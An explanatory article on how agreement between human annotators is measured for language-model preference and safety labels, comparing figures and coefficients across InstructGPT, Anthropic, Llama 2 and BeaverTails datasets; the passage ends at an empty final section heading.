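# Inter-annotator agreement and label noise in human preference and safety data

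## What do preference and safety labels record, and how is agreement measured?

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which people who label the same material independently give it the same labels. Linguists and doctors have measured it for decades, because their results often depend on someone's judgement of a sentence or a scan. Developers of language models now also pay annotators to judge which of two responses to a prompt is better (a preference comparison), or whether a prompt or response is harmful (a safety label), and they train and test models on these judgements.

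Annotators often disagree. Some of the disagreement is label noise, meaning labels that differ from what the dataset's makers meant to record, for instance because an annotator misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. Some comes from contested items, which careful annotators who understand the task still label differently. A single agreement figure combines the two. To interpret it, readers need to know what the annotators saw, what the developers kept of their answers, and how agreement was calculated.

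### From one choice to a trained model

Developers usually use labels to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a convenient example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the labelling in detail.

A user asks for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career, and a language model writes several responses. An annotator, one of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI, infers what the user wanted and ranks the responses. If the annotator ranks response A above response B, the dataset records the prompt, the winner and the loser. Training uses nothing else about that pair, so it makes no difference whether the annotator hesitated for a minute or saw at once that B was poor. The user does not rank the responses,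 and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator who sees only the prompt may misjudge what the user intended.

Next the team trains a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of word probabilities. That number is a score for a response to a given prompt. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, after which it could score responses that no person had read. In the last stage the team trains the policy, the language model that users will talk to. The policy writes responses to about 31,000 more prompts that have no human labels, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. At this stage the annotator's choice between A and B affects the policy only through those scores.

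Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's score is implicit in how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did, so label errors affect the policy directly.

### How a choice becomes a score

To learn scores from choices, developers need a rule that connects the two. Most RLHF work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

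P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula by assuming that each response has a fixed value, that the annotator perceives this value with random noise, and that the annotator picks whichever response seems better at that moment. Some researchers multiply the scores by a precision factor, which is high for a careful annotator and zero for one who picks at random. The plain formula sets this factor to 1 for every annotator.

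This model uses a single r for all annotators, so a conflict of values looks the same as a close call. If 60% of annotators choose A, the formula gives a score gap of about 0.4, whether everyone found the two responses nearly equal or 60% thought A plainly better and 40% thought it plainly worse.

The team behind InstructGPT fitted its reward model by minimising this loss:

loss(θ) = −(1/C(K,2)) · E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

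Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred response, and y_l is the rejected one. The reward model has parameters θ and gives response y the score r_θ(x, y). E denotes the average over the dataset of comparisons. K is the number of responses the annotator ranked for one prompt, between four and nine, and C(K,2) = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs they form, which is six for four responses and 36 for nine. Dividing by C(K,2) keeps prompts with long rankings from outweighing the others.

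Minimising the loss means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the reward model scores the winner 2 points higher, that comparison adds only 0.13 to the loss. If the label is reversed, the comparison adds 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards each other whether or not the label is correct.

Collecting rankings saves time, but the resulting comparisons are not independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all pairs into one pool, the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together. One mistake can also affect many comparisons. An annotator who mistakenly ranks the worst of nine responses first reverses eight of them. A ranking cannot contain A over B, B over C and C over A, so an annotator's inconsistencies within a prompt never appear in the data.

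### What else annotators record

A preference label usually records only which response won, which is less than the annotator could have expressed. InstructGPT's labelling interface encouraged annotators to mark responses of similar quality as ties. The researchers dropped these ties before training the reward model, which removed the clearest evidence that annotators found a pair too close to call. Some other projects ask annotators whether the winner is slightly or much better. InstructGPT's annotators did not rate this, though they did rate the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7.

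Two annotators can agree on which of two responses is better but disagree on both ratings, as when one rates the responses 6 and 5 and the other rates them 3 and 2. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which preferences inferred from ratings disagreed significantly with preferences from rankings, for both human and AI annotators. An agreement figure therefore depends on the label format as well as the annotators.

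Safety labels are usually yes-or-no answers. InstructGPT's annotators marked whether a response contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Early in the project, they instead judged whether a response was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Narrower questions are easier to answer consistently, but each covers only part of what the broader question was meant to measure.

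Graded scales can also be ambiguous. In a separate test of toxicity, annotators used 0 for text that is not toxic, 1 for text that is slightly toxic "or could be considered toxic by some people", and 2 for text that is unambiguously toxic. The middle value covers both mild toxicity and the annotator's guess that others would disagree, and nobody can tell afterwards which one the annotator meant.

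What a label means also depends on the instructions annotators receive. The InstructGPT team told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation. An annotator comparing a helpful response to a dangerous request with a refusal could therefore correctly choose the helpful response under the first instructions and the refusal under the second.

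### The agreement rate and the correction for chance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, a, which is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It differs from self-consistency, which is how often one annotator repeats a label when shown the same item again.

With more than two annotators, agreement has to be defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) lists several options: everyone agrees, a majority agrees, or agreement is averaged over all pairs of annotators, which is the most common choice. These options give very different results. If five annotators split four to one, a majority agrees but not everyone does, and six of the ten pairs agree, for a pairwise rate of 0.6. A three-to-two split also has a majority, but its pairwise rate is 0.4.

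Some agreement would occur even if nobody read the responses. Two people who toss coins over a two-way choice match half the time, and with three options they match a third of the time. Chance-corrected coefficients take this share out:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

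Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs of responses. Both choose the left-hand response on 37 pairs and the right-hand one on 36, so they agree on 73 and a = 0.73. One annotator chose left 50 times, the other 51 times. If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would have picked left on 0.50 × 0.51 of the pairs and right on 0.50 × 0.49, for a total agreement of 0.50. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46. Equivalently, the annotators disagreed on 27 pairs, which is 54% of the 50 expected by chance.

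When both answers are equally common, the correction always takes this form. Expected agreement is then 0.5, and

kappa = (a − 0.5)/0.5 = 2a − 1

In Cohen's kappa, the agreement expected by chance is one half if at least one of the two annotators splits their choices evenly between two options, because the other would then match half of those choices by chance however they label. Preference comparisons usually come close to this condition if the interface shuffles which response appears on the left. Kappa then only rescales the agreement rate and adds no information. In safety data, however, harmful items are often rare, so expected agreement can be far above one half.

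The chance correction helps when comparing studies that offer different numbers of options. Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers in an early RLHF project by Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing among four responses, while researchers in a later project by Stiennon and colleagues agreed 73% of the time when choosing between two. If every option was chosen about equally often, chance agreement is 25% with four options and 50% with two. The corrected scores are then (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.47 and (0.73 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.46, so the two groups agreed about equally well.

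### Which coefficient, and what counts as good

The common agreement coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate expected agreement. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two people label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information. They agree on 70, and one uses "statement" 40 times and the other 30 times. The table applies each coefficient to these counts. The values for alpha and AC1 come from their formulas, not from the survey.

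| Coefficient | How it differs from the others | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators; expected agreement comes from each one's own label frequencies | 0.35 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more annotators; expected agreement comes from everybody's labels pooled | 0.34 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled labels with a correction for small samples; allows missing labels and partial credit on ordered scales | 0.34 |
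| Gwet's AC1 | Pooled labels, but expected agreement shrinks as one label becomes rarer | 0.45 |
| Gwet's AC2 | AC1 with partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale | 0.45, as there are only two labels |

Artstein and Poesio explain that Fleiss' kappa, despite its name, extends Scott's pi, an older coefficient, to more annotators, rather than Cohen's kappa. The coefficients in the first three rows seldom differ much on data like these. AC1 differs more because it uses another formula for chance agreement. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* gives this expected agreement for two labels as 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of one label. At p = 0.5 this equals one half, as it does for the kappas, and all five coefficients are 0.46 in the example with 73 agreements.

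The choice of agreement measure matters more on ordered scales. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of legal search results and answers with human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the agreement rate was 0.56, Cohen's kappa 0.35, Krippendorff's alpha 0.70 and AC2 0.78 in its more lenient weighting. Basic Cohen's kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as complete disagreement, while AC2 counts it as mostly agreement. A reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude that the model's ratings were very close to human ratings or very far from them.

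Many papers describe the agreement coefficient in words, usually with the bands that Landis and Koch proposed, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. By these bands, GPT-4o's agreement with the human ratings is fair under Cohen's kappa and substantial under Krippendorff's alpha. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the bands to AC1, because its values are not comparable with kappa's.

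Computational linguists have long used a different cut-off, 0.67, which is also a convention. On balanced two-way comparisons, it requires about 84% agreement. Ouyang and colleagues called the 72.6% agreement among their annotators "quite high" for such a complex task. If the answers are balanced, that rate gives a kappa of 0.45, which is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale but well below the linguists' cut-off. None of these judgments is more correct than the others. According to Artstein and Poesio, the level of agreement a study needs depends on its purpose, which labels such as "moderate" don't take into account.

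### Three percentages that look alike

Reports on preference data give percentages in the seventies for three different quantities. InstructGPT reports all three, within a few points of each other.

Annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). This measures how consistent they were but doesn't show that they were right, because, as Artstein and Poesio note, two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

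Agreement between annotators and researchers shows how closely the annotators apply the standard the researchers had in mind. To screen candidates for hiring, Ouyang and colleagues labelled a set of sensitive texts and ranked some responses themselves, then favoured candidates who matched them on roughly 75% of the items in each task. A second group, hired without this test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did. Screening apparently did little to raise agreement among annotators, although the comparison is only fair if both groups had equally hard items.

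Researchers can agree with each other much more often than they agree with annotators. In the project by Ziegler and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the annotators only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators in detail and stayed in constant contact with them. Researcher–annotator agreement reached 77%, about as high as agreement among the researchers.

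A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it scores the annotator's chosen response higher. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The labels used to measure accuracy include annotators' mistakes, so a reward model's correct prediction counts as an error when the annotator chose the wrong response.

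InstructGPT's reward model predicted annotators' preferences correctly 72.4% of the time, and annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. These similar rates don't show that the model predicts people as well as possible, because a model can score higher than the agreement rate. If three quarters of annotators prefer A, a model that always predicts A matches a randomly chosen annotator 75% of the time, while two randomly chosen annotators match each other only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A reward model that had fully learned the majority's preferences should therefore have scored above 72.6%.

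## How often did annotators agree in the best-known preference datasets?

Published agreement rates in the best-known preference datasets range from 38% to 77%, but the teams measured agreement in different ways. Some compared annotators with each other, and others compared them with researchers. One team asked for the best of four responses, while others asked which of two was better. Two teams also excluded pairs that someone had found too close to choose between.

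The earliest figures come from OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on human choices. Annotators picked the most positive and happy of four continuations of a short book excerpt in one task, and the best of four summaries of a Reddit post in another. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts again, but had annotators compare two summaries at a time. Ouyang and colleagues use that project as a point of comparison for InstructGPT, which covered a much wider range of requests, most of them from OpenAI's customers.

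Two other developers had annotators write the prompts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes data that Anthropic collected through conversations in which annotators saw two replies at each turn. Annotators asking for help chose the more helpful reply, and those trying to provoke bad behaviour chose the more harmful one. Meta's annotators, working on Llama 2 in 2023, also wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses.

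### Whose choices the teams compared

Only the two early OpenAI projects published agreement among annotators, among researchers, and between the two groups. Ziegler and colleagues gave 5% of their queries to five annotators each, then had two researchers label 100 of those queries. On the book continuations, two annotators agreed 38% of the time, a researcher and an annotator 44%, and two researchers 62%. On the Reddit summaries, the corresponding rates were 46%, 38% and 61%.

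Chance-corrected agreement among annotators was 0.17 on the continuations and 0.28 on the summaries, while the researchers reached 0.49 and 0.48. On a balanced two-way choice, a score of 0.17 would correspond to 59% agreement and 0.49 to about 75%.

These rates come from an appendix, and the paper's main text contradicts them. In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues give 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators, and Kaufmann and colleagues repeat this in their survey. The appendix is probably right, because it lists each pairing separately with a margin of error.

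The figures involving researchers are rough. Their 5-point margin is about one standard error for a sample of 100, so a 95% interval would extend roughly 10 points either way. On the summaries, annotators agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, but the 8-point gap could be chance. If it is real, the annotators shared a standard that the researchers did not. Some independent evidence supports this. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the text, and annotators preferred the results to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators looked for copied sentences as a quick check that a summary was accurate.

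The published rates for InstructGPT, 72.6% and 77.3%, measure only how often annotators agreed with each other, while the published rate for Anthropic's data, about 63%, measures only how often annotators agreed with researchers. Bai and colleagues call their figure poor next to those of the two recent OpenAI projects, but only the 2020 summarisation project published a rate of agreement between annotators and researchers. Its annotators chose the same summary as the researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons and about 73% of the time across the training data. Anthropic's rate is about 10 points below the lower of these figures.

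Part of that gap may exist because an Anthropic annotator had written the conversation and knew what they wanted from it, whereas a researcher who labelled the same comparison later had to infer this from the text. The annotators for InstructGPT and the Reddit summaries usually judged responses to text that neither they nor the researchers had written. Careless reading may also have contributed. Bai and colleagues did not expect annotators to do much fact-checking, and found that annotators often preferred responses with broken web links.

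### Close pairs and clear winners

Agreement also depends heavily on which responses people compare. In the 2020 project, researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same policy after reinforcement learning. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, where one summary came from a weaker model and the other from the person who wrote the post. With the same people applying the same standard, a dataset split evenly between these two kinds of pair would show 72.5% agreement, while one with four hard pairs for every easy one would show 68%.

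The project's best-known figures, 77% agreement between researchers and annotators and 73% among researchers, cover only pairs of summaries from a small model that had been trained on human-written summaries but not yet on preferences. The team chose these pairs because researchers had labelled more of them than of any other kind. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time across the training data and 66.9% of the time on summaries of news articles.

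Ziegler and colleagues also measured agreement on a restricted sample. The 100 queries their researchers labelled all contained responses from the language model before reinforcement learning. Later in training, annotators compared responses from the improving policy, and much of that work involved choosing between similar responses. The authors say such pairs often have no clear right answer, so agreement on the full training data may have been lower than their figures.

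In Meta's results for Llama 2, agreement also depended on difficulty, although Meta measured it with Gwet's AC2 instead of a percentage. After the models were trained, three annotators independently judged each comparison between Llama 2 and a rival model on a seven-point helpfulness scale. The evaluation covered about 4,000 prompts. AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the models compared. It was near the bottom of the range when the two models won about equally often, as with the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, and near the top when one model was clearly better.

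This range is not comparable to the chance-corrected 0.45 for InstructGPT's training annotators, although the numbers are close, because AC2 gives partial credit for near misses. It also covers only Meta's final evaluation. In its main account of the million or so comparisons it collected to train its reward models, Meta reports that annotators agreed more often when the responses were clearly different, but it gives no rate. The 63% to 65% figures in that account are reward-model accuracies, not agreement rates.

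Anthropic's 63% may come from an unusually difficult sample. Bai and colleagues calculated it after the fact from about 320 comparisons, which they suspect were unrepresentative because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. The sample is also small. If each comparison had one researcher's label, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 68%.

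The sample also came from a test set that mixed two tasks, drawn from data with about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness, so agreement on either task could differ from the overall rate. The test set excluded the 22,000 comparisons that annotators made in the final phase of the project, when they were talking to better models. Bai and colleagues think the quality of their annotators probably improved over time, so the 63% may understate agreement in the later data. But better models also produce more responses that are hard to tell apart in quality, which could lower agreement.

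As Llama 2 improved, Meta's annotators marked a sharply rising share of pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure". If agreement falls from one version of a dataset to the next, it may only mean that the model stopped producing obviously bad responses. It doesn't show that the annotators became less careful.

People disagree even when someone has deliberately made one response better. In the 2020 project, annotators made small edits to improve summaries, and other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. Anthropic had earlier written a set of comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each with an intended answer, and Bai and colleagues cite an average human score of 75% on these. Both rates measure agreement with an intended answer, so they are not directly comparable with agreement between two annotators, but they suggest that 100% is an unrealistic target for preference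 comparisons.

### Ties, weak preferences and skipped prompts

Removing close calls raises the agreement rate, and the effect can be large. The 2020 project excluded every comparison on which the annotator or the researcher expressed indifference. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs and may call a tie. They both name a winner on 70 pairs, and they name the same one on 54 of those. They both call a tie on 10 pairs, and only one of them does on the other 20. Excluding every pair with a tie gives an agreement rate of 77% (54 of 70). Counting a tie as a third answer gives 64% (54 plus 10, out of 100).

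Both calculations are valid. The first measures how often two people with definite preferences agree. The second also counts the cases where one person sees a difference and the other doesn't.

Bai and colleagues used a different filter. Annotators rated how strongly they preferred the chosen reply, and the team kept only comparisons rated above the weakest setting. The 63% agreement therefore covers only comparisons on which the annotator expressed at least some confidence. These could still include pairs that the researcher found nearly equal, because the filter used only the annotator's rating. Agreement on all the comparisons that annotators labelled would probably have been lower.

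InstructGPT's rates are harder to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues report both in one sentence that omits the number of comparisons and the treatment of ties. Their interface encouraged ties, so the way they were counted could have changed the rates by several percentage points. The researchers also told annotators to skip prompts where the task was very unclear and, generally, evaluations they lacked the expertise to make. Both instructions probably removed items that people would have disagreed on.

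By contrast, Ziegler and colleagues required annotators to choose one of four responses, even when the responses were similar. Their low agreement rates therefore include close calls that the other OpenAI summarisation project excluded. Correcting for chance accounts for the number of options, but not for whether close calls were included.

### What screening and training changed

The two summarisation projects provide the best evidence that training annotators can raise agreement, because both used Reddit posts and compared researchers with annotators.

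Scale AI supplied the annotators for Ziegler and colleagues' study and handled quality control. A few trusted annotators labelled a large number of queries, and Scale kept those on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these test items into the work of its freelancers and removed people who did badly. This can catch someone who clicks at random, but it is a weaker check on how an annotator handles close pairs, because the test includes only items that people already agree on. The researchers also needed labels quickly, because they collected them while the policy was training. They concluded that data quality had limited their results.

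For the second project, OpenAI collected labels in large batches and worked much more closely with the annotators. During paid training, annotators sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, gave them regular feedback, and fired the weakest.

Chance-corrected agreement between researchers and annotators rose from 0.17 in the first project to 0.54 in the second, or 0.46 across the training data. Agreement among researchers barely changed, though it should also have risen if the task had simply become easier. More likely, the annotators learned to apply the researchers' standard. Part of the gain comes from the team dismissing people who disagreed with it, and part may come from excluding ties.

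The researchers in the second project also agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. This isn't inter-annotator agreement in the usual sense, because the judgements were no longer independent. The team also didn't report how often they had agreed on the same comparisons before discussing them. Still, the figure suggests that researchers could settle many of their differences by pointing out details to each other or deciding which quality mattered more, though some may simply have given way.

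Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach to training and selecting annotators. Bai and colleagues mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected people by spot-checking their writing, on the theory that those who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge replies well. At the time of selection, about 20 annotators had produced some 80% of the data. The team did not remove anyone for disagreeing with researchers, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Under that policy, a 63% agreement rate between annotators and researchers is unsurprising. It shows that the two groups often applied different standards, but it doesn't measure how well the trained models behave, which is what would show whether the policy worked.

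InstructGPT seems to provide evidence against screening. Its training annotators had passed a screening test, but their agreement rate was 4.7 points lower than that of the held-out annotators, who came from the same suppliers and took no test. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

But the two groups did different work. Held-out annotators produced no training data and judged only the finished models against a baseline. Some of those models were much better than others, so many pairs may have had a clear winner. Training annotators also ranked responses during development, and most of those responses came from similar models. They worked under two sets of instructions with different priorities. If their 72.6% includes this development work, harder pairs could explain the gap.

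The held-out annotators, who were not screened, may also have agreed more because they relied on the same simple cues, such as length or a confident tone. Screening favoured people who could spot sensitive content, and people who notice more in a response have more to disagree about. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how often the held-out annotators agreed with researchers, which would help to test this explanation. We therefore cannot conclude from the held-out group's 77.3% agreement rate that the screening test was useless, or that this group gave better labels.

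Ouyang and colleagues hired the held-out group to check whether people outside the training team would also prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3. The group preferred it at about the same rate as the training team. Two groups can favour the same model overall while disagreeing about many individual responses, so this result doesn't depend on either agreement rate being high.

### How much of the data has a second opinion

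Most comparisons in these datasets have only one label. Ouyang and colleagues say they usually had only one annotator label each comparison, to save money. In the 2020 summarisation project, most comparisons also went to one person, although between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. Anthropic's annotators labelled their own conversations as they had them, so a second opinion required someone else to read the transcript afterwards.

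Measuring agreement on even a small share of queries takes substantial extra labelling. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five annotators, which raised the number of labels per 100 queries from 100 to 120.

An agreement rate from a small shared sample can estimate how often a second annotator would disagree with the first on similar comparisons, but not which comparisons outside the sample are in dispute. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that more labels per comparison could help find the areas where annotators disagree, and where one model is therefore unlikely to suit all of them.

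The last column of the table corrects the percentages for chance. The correction assumes that people chose every option equally often and that the published rates for two-way comparisons exclude ties.

| Dataset | Who was compared | Items | Left out | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI book continuations, 2019 | Two annotators | Best of four | No tie option | 38% ± 2 | 0.17 |
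| | Researcher and annotator | 100 queries, model before reinforcement learning | No tie option | 44% ± 5 | 0.25 |
| | Two researchers | Same 100 queries | No tie option | 62% ± 5 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI Reddit summaries, 2019 | Two annotators | Best of four | No tie option | 46% ± 2 | 0.28 |
| | Researcher and annotator | 100 queries, model before reinforcement learning | No tie option | 38% ± 5 | 0.17 |
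| | Two researchers | Same 100 queries | No tie option | 61% ± 5 | 0.48 |
| OpenAI Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researcher and annotator | Pairs from one small supervised model | Pairs that either person found equal | 77% ± 2 | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | Pairs from one small supervised model | Pairs that either person found equal | 73% ± 4 | 0.46 |
| | Two annotators | Training data | Treatment of ties not stated with the rate | 72% | 0.44 |
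| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two training annotators | Not stated with the rate | Very unclear prompts; treatment of ties not stated with the rate | 72.6% ± 1.5 | 0.45 |
| | Two held-out annotators | Not stated with the rate | Very unclear prompts; treatment of ties not stated with the rate | 77.3% ± 1.3 | 0.55 |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless, 2022 | Researcher and annotator | About 320 test comparisons, possibly unrepresentative | Comparisons with the weakest preference | About 63% | 0.26 |
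| Llama 2 helpfulness, 2023 | Three annotators | Final evaluation, about 4,000 prompts | No exclusions stated with the score | No percentage given | AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 |

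## How often do annotators agree on what is harmful?

Published agreement on safety labels varies even more than agreement on preferences. Some teams report chance-corrected scores around 0.3, and others above 0.9. Differences in the task and the annotators explain part of this range, as do the choice of coefficient and how rare harmful responses were in the material.

### Anthropic's reviewers and Meta's annotators

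In red teaming, people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour so that its developers can find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes nearly 39,000 such attempts, which Anthropic collected from 324 crowdworkers. Each attacker rated their own success from 0 to 4. As with its preference data, Anthropic did not define "harmful" for them.

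To test whether other people shared the attackers' judgement, the team had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts on how successfully the attacker had made the assistant "say something bad". Fleiss' kappa across the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32. Converting the ratings to yes or no, with 3 and 4 counted as success, raised it to 0.49, and also excluding the attacker's ratings raised it to 0.55.

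Part of the rise from 0.32 comes from the change in scale. Fleiss' kappa counts ratings of 3 and 4 as a full disagreement, even though they are close, but they count as agreement once both mean yes.

Leaving out the attacker raised agreement because attackers and reviewers agreed less than the reviewers did among themselves. Half of the six pairs among four people include the attacker, so the yes-or-no scores imply a kappa of roughly 0.43 for those pairs. As in Anthropic's preference data, the people who held the conversation knew what they wanted from it, and the attackers were also grading their own work. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted that all their crowdworkers had the expertise to judge technical responses. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can't tell whether instructions for making a drug would work.

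Agreement scores were much higher in Meta's safety evaluation of Llama 2. Three annotators rated each response to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a scale from 1 (a severe safety violation) to 5 (no violation and very helpful). Agreement, measured with Gwet's coefficients, ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches and averaged 0.92 on responses from Llama 2-Chat, the version trained for conversation.

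Meta's task was probably easier, because the company defined every point on the scale. But Llama 2-Chat's responses were also mostly safe. One version had an average rating of 4.45, which is only possible if most ratings were 4 or 5. Meta noticed that agreement was lower on batches from models that often broke the rules, such as Vicuna, than on batches from models that seldom did.

Changing the coefficient would not close the gap by itself. Kappa and AC1 differ greatly only when one answer is rare, and Anthropic's attackers called about 35% of their attempts successful. If the same share applied to the reviewed transcripts, a kappa of 0.49 would correspond to about 77% agreement and an AC1 of about 0.57.

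### When almost every response is safe

Suppose two annotators read 100 responses and each flags four as harmful, including two that they both flag. They agree on 96 responses: the two that both flagged and the 94 that neither flagged.

For Cohen's kappa, expected agreement is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.923, because two people who each flag 4% of responses at random will usually both leave a given response unflagged. With observed agreement of 0.96, kappa is (0.96 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. For AC1, expected agreement is 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.077, so the coefficient is (0.96 − 0.077)/(1 − 0.077), or about 0.96.

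The 96% agreement rate is how often a second annotator would give a response from this batch the same label. Kappa measures how much more the annotators agreed than if each had assigned the same number of flags at random, so it comes closer to showing whether they can tell harmful responses from harmless ones. AC1 estimates agreement beyond what guessing would produce, assuming that people guess only on hard items and that a batch with very few flags contains few hard items.

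None of the three measures shows directly how often the annotators agree that something is harmful. In this example, when one annotator flags a response, the other flags it only half the time. If none of their flags had overlapped, they would still have agreed on 92% of responses, with an AC1 of 0.91 and a kappa of −0.04. Meta's 0.92 isn't directly comparable because it is an AC2 on a graded scale, but the example shows that a Gwet score can be high on mostly safe material even when annotators agree poorly on violations. Studies of rare harms should therefore also report agreement on the flagged items alone.

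For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three annotators labelled tweets in several languages. They agreed more than 97% of the time on both scams and adult content, but average Fleiss' kappa was 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams, which were rare and harder to label consistently.

When harm is rare, one or two responses can determine kappa. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, had two native speakers judge the responses of six models in each of three languages. The lowest kappa for harm was 0.66, on about 120 Yoruba responses from Qwen3 32B. Only about 1% of these were harmful, so a single disagreement could produce that score if both annotators flagged one response and one of them also flagged another. Kappa was similar, at 0.70, on GPT-4o Mini's English responses,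 but 18% of those were harmful, so the score implies ten or eleven disagreements in a sample of the same size.

Splitting the results by label makes such differences visible. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three of the authors each checked 76 responses that an automated judge had labelled safe and 76 it had labelled unsafe. Each overturned at most three of the safe labels, but they overturned 5, 7 and 15 of the unsafe ones. The overall agreement rate, about 93%, does not show that the judge was stricter than the people or that one person overturned three times as many unsafe labels as another.

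### Safe or unsafe, and which is worse

Harmful responses are common in BeaverTails, a public dataset from Peking University, so its agreement rates are easier to interpret. For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), more than 70 crowdworkers checked answers to provocative questions against 14 categories of harm. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The crowdworkers labeled 55% of answers unsafe and agreed with each other on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.7% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance was about 0.63.

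The crowdworkers also ranked answers to the same question by harmlessness. They agreed only 60.9% of the time, or about 0.22 when corrected for chance, if the choices were balanced. They agreed slightly more often about which answer was more helpful (62.4%).

The low figure for harmlessness is surprising because annotators saw the safety labels before ranking the answers and had to rank safe answers above unsafe ones. This rule should have settled most pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, so most of the disagreement probably came from pairs in which both answers had the same label. People may readily agree that two answers are harmful but disagree about which is worse, and a reward model trained on harmlessness comparisons has to learn from these less consistent rankings.

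*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a later dataset from the same university that used pass marks for quality control. GPT-4 inspected 20% of the labelled data, and the team accepted batches in which at least 80% passed. Human checkers then inspected a 10% sample and required at least 85% to pass. These pass marks don't measure agreement between independent annotators, because a checker may accept a defensible label they would not have chosen, and GPT-4 had also supplied information to the annotators whose work it inspected.

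High agreement also holds only under the safety policy the annotators followed. *CourtGuard* (2026) compares the PKU-SafeRLHF labels with judgements under a stricter policy. The labels that changed were mostly for responses that used a neutral tone to give facts relevant to causing harm. The original policy could treat such a response as safe, while the stricter one treated it as helping someone do harm. Because this difference comes from the policies, more careful annotators would not have removed it.

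### Prompts, responses and refusals

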